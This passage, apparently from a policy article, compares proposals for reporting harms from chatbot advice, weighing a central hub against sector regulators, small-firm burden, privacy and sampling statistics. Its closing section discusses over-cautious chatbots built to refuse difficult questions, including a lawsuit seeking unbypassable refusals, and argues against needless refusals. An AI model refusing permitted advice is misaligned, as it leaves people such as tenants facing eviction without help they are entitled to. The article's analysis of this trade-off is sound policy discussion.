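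| Stein and colleagues | Companies that host models or build applications supply usage data, to combine with incident reports | Governments | Better evidence for decisions under other laws |
| Reiter | Chatbot companies by law; users through an easy reporting route | Government, perhaps through product safety bodies | Not specified, though product safety bodies can often order recalls |

California's SB 53 covers developers based on how much computing power they use, but a modest model in a popular legal app could mislead more people than a powerful model that few consumers use. The number of users, which Bommasani and colleagues consider as another possible measure, would suit advice better.

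Stein and colleagues' proposal would make the others more useful by supplying data on how much the AI systems are used, so that the number of reported incidents could be compared with the amount of use. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that their system would need such data to show how large a risk is.

Reiter wants to extend product safety reporting to chatbots, partly because companies treat usage data and user feedback as commercial secrets. This could start sooner than a new AI agency, since product safety bodies already take complaints from the public. But those bodies know more about faulty appliances than about subjects such as inheritance law, and in Britain they would probably need new powers over software.

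### One hub or many regulators?

A central hub could find faults that affect advice on several subjects. Suppose an update makes a chatbot less likely to ask about a user's circumstances before it gives advice. A health regulator receives 12 complaints, a financial regulator 9, a legal regulator 8 and a housing authority 6. Each might dismiss its complaints as isolated mistakes, but a hub would see 35 complaints in total and that all four sets began in the same week.

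Sector regulators are better than a new hub at judging whether advice was wrong and what to do about it, and they have powers the hub would lack. Gailmard and colleagues would therefore use existing systems where possible. For example, a report about a medical device would still go to the FDA.

Forwarding works only when somebody has authority over the subject. The hub could send a complaint about a symptom app to the FDA, but it would have nowhere obvious to send one about a chatbot that encouraged a divorce. A consumer protection agency such as the FTC could take the complaints that no one else covers, if it had the staff. Money is a constraint. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of only $10 million in 2024.

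Voting advice needs different treatment because a government that could order changes to what chatbots say about political parties could favour its own party. An independent body that publishes test results, as the Dutch authority did, would be much safer, even though it couldn't force a company to change anything.

### Would reporting do more harm than good?

**Burden on small firms.** Filing reports would take little time. If a company had 10,000 weekly users and one in 100,000 reported a serious injury each week, it would file about five reports a year. At two hours each, roughly what American crash reports take, that is about ten hours a year. Searching conversations for harm that nobody has reported would take far more work. A sensible rule would make every company pass on serious complaints but require active monitoring only from those with many users. A small law firm could then forward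 a complaint to its chatbot's supplier, which is better placed to find the fault.

**Privacy.** A conversation about a marriage contains private details about two people, only one of whom chose to share them. A company's first report could therefore leave out the conversation, and investigators who needed it could ask the user for permission. This would slow some investigations. A user who had died couldn't give permission, so the law would also need to let relatives or a court give it.

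Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad reporting criteria can make serious reports hard to find among minor ones, so they would start with severe events such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. This saves investigators time but leaves most everyday advice to the voluntary part of the system. They acknowledge that a narrow focus could also direct resources towards more speculative harms.

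Voluntary reports would still be useful even if the office couldn't read them all. Suppose it receives 50,000 a month and staff can read a random 5 percent. If 60 of the reports describe the same fault, staff have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, but only a 58 percent chance of seeing at least three, the number medicines regulators often require for a signal. Software could group similar reports first, as it already does for reports of drug side effects, and staff could then read a few from each group.

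**Over-cautious chatbots.** Companies could reduce their number of reports by having chatbots refuse difficult questions. Winters' lawsuit similarly asks that chatbots be built to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way for users to get around the refusal. But going without advice also has risks, as Wu and colleagues' test showed, and refusals may send people to worse sources. Reiter argues that someone who switches from TikTok to a chatbot for health information is probably safer, and that abandoning chatbots would be a mistake.

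A chatbot's refusal to give advice does less harm when people have a good alternative. A Dutch voter who is turned away can use the online voting guide StemWijzer in a few minutes, but a tenant facing eviction next week may not be able to afford a lawyer. A reporting system that counts only harmful answers would treat both refusals as successes. To discourage needless refusals, it could also accept complaints about withheld advice, and testers could include questions that a good adviser should answer.
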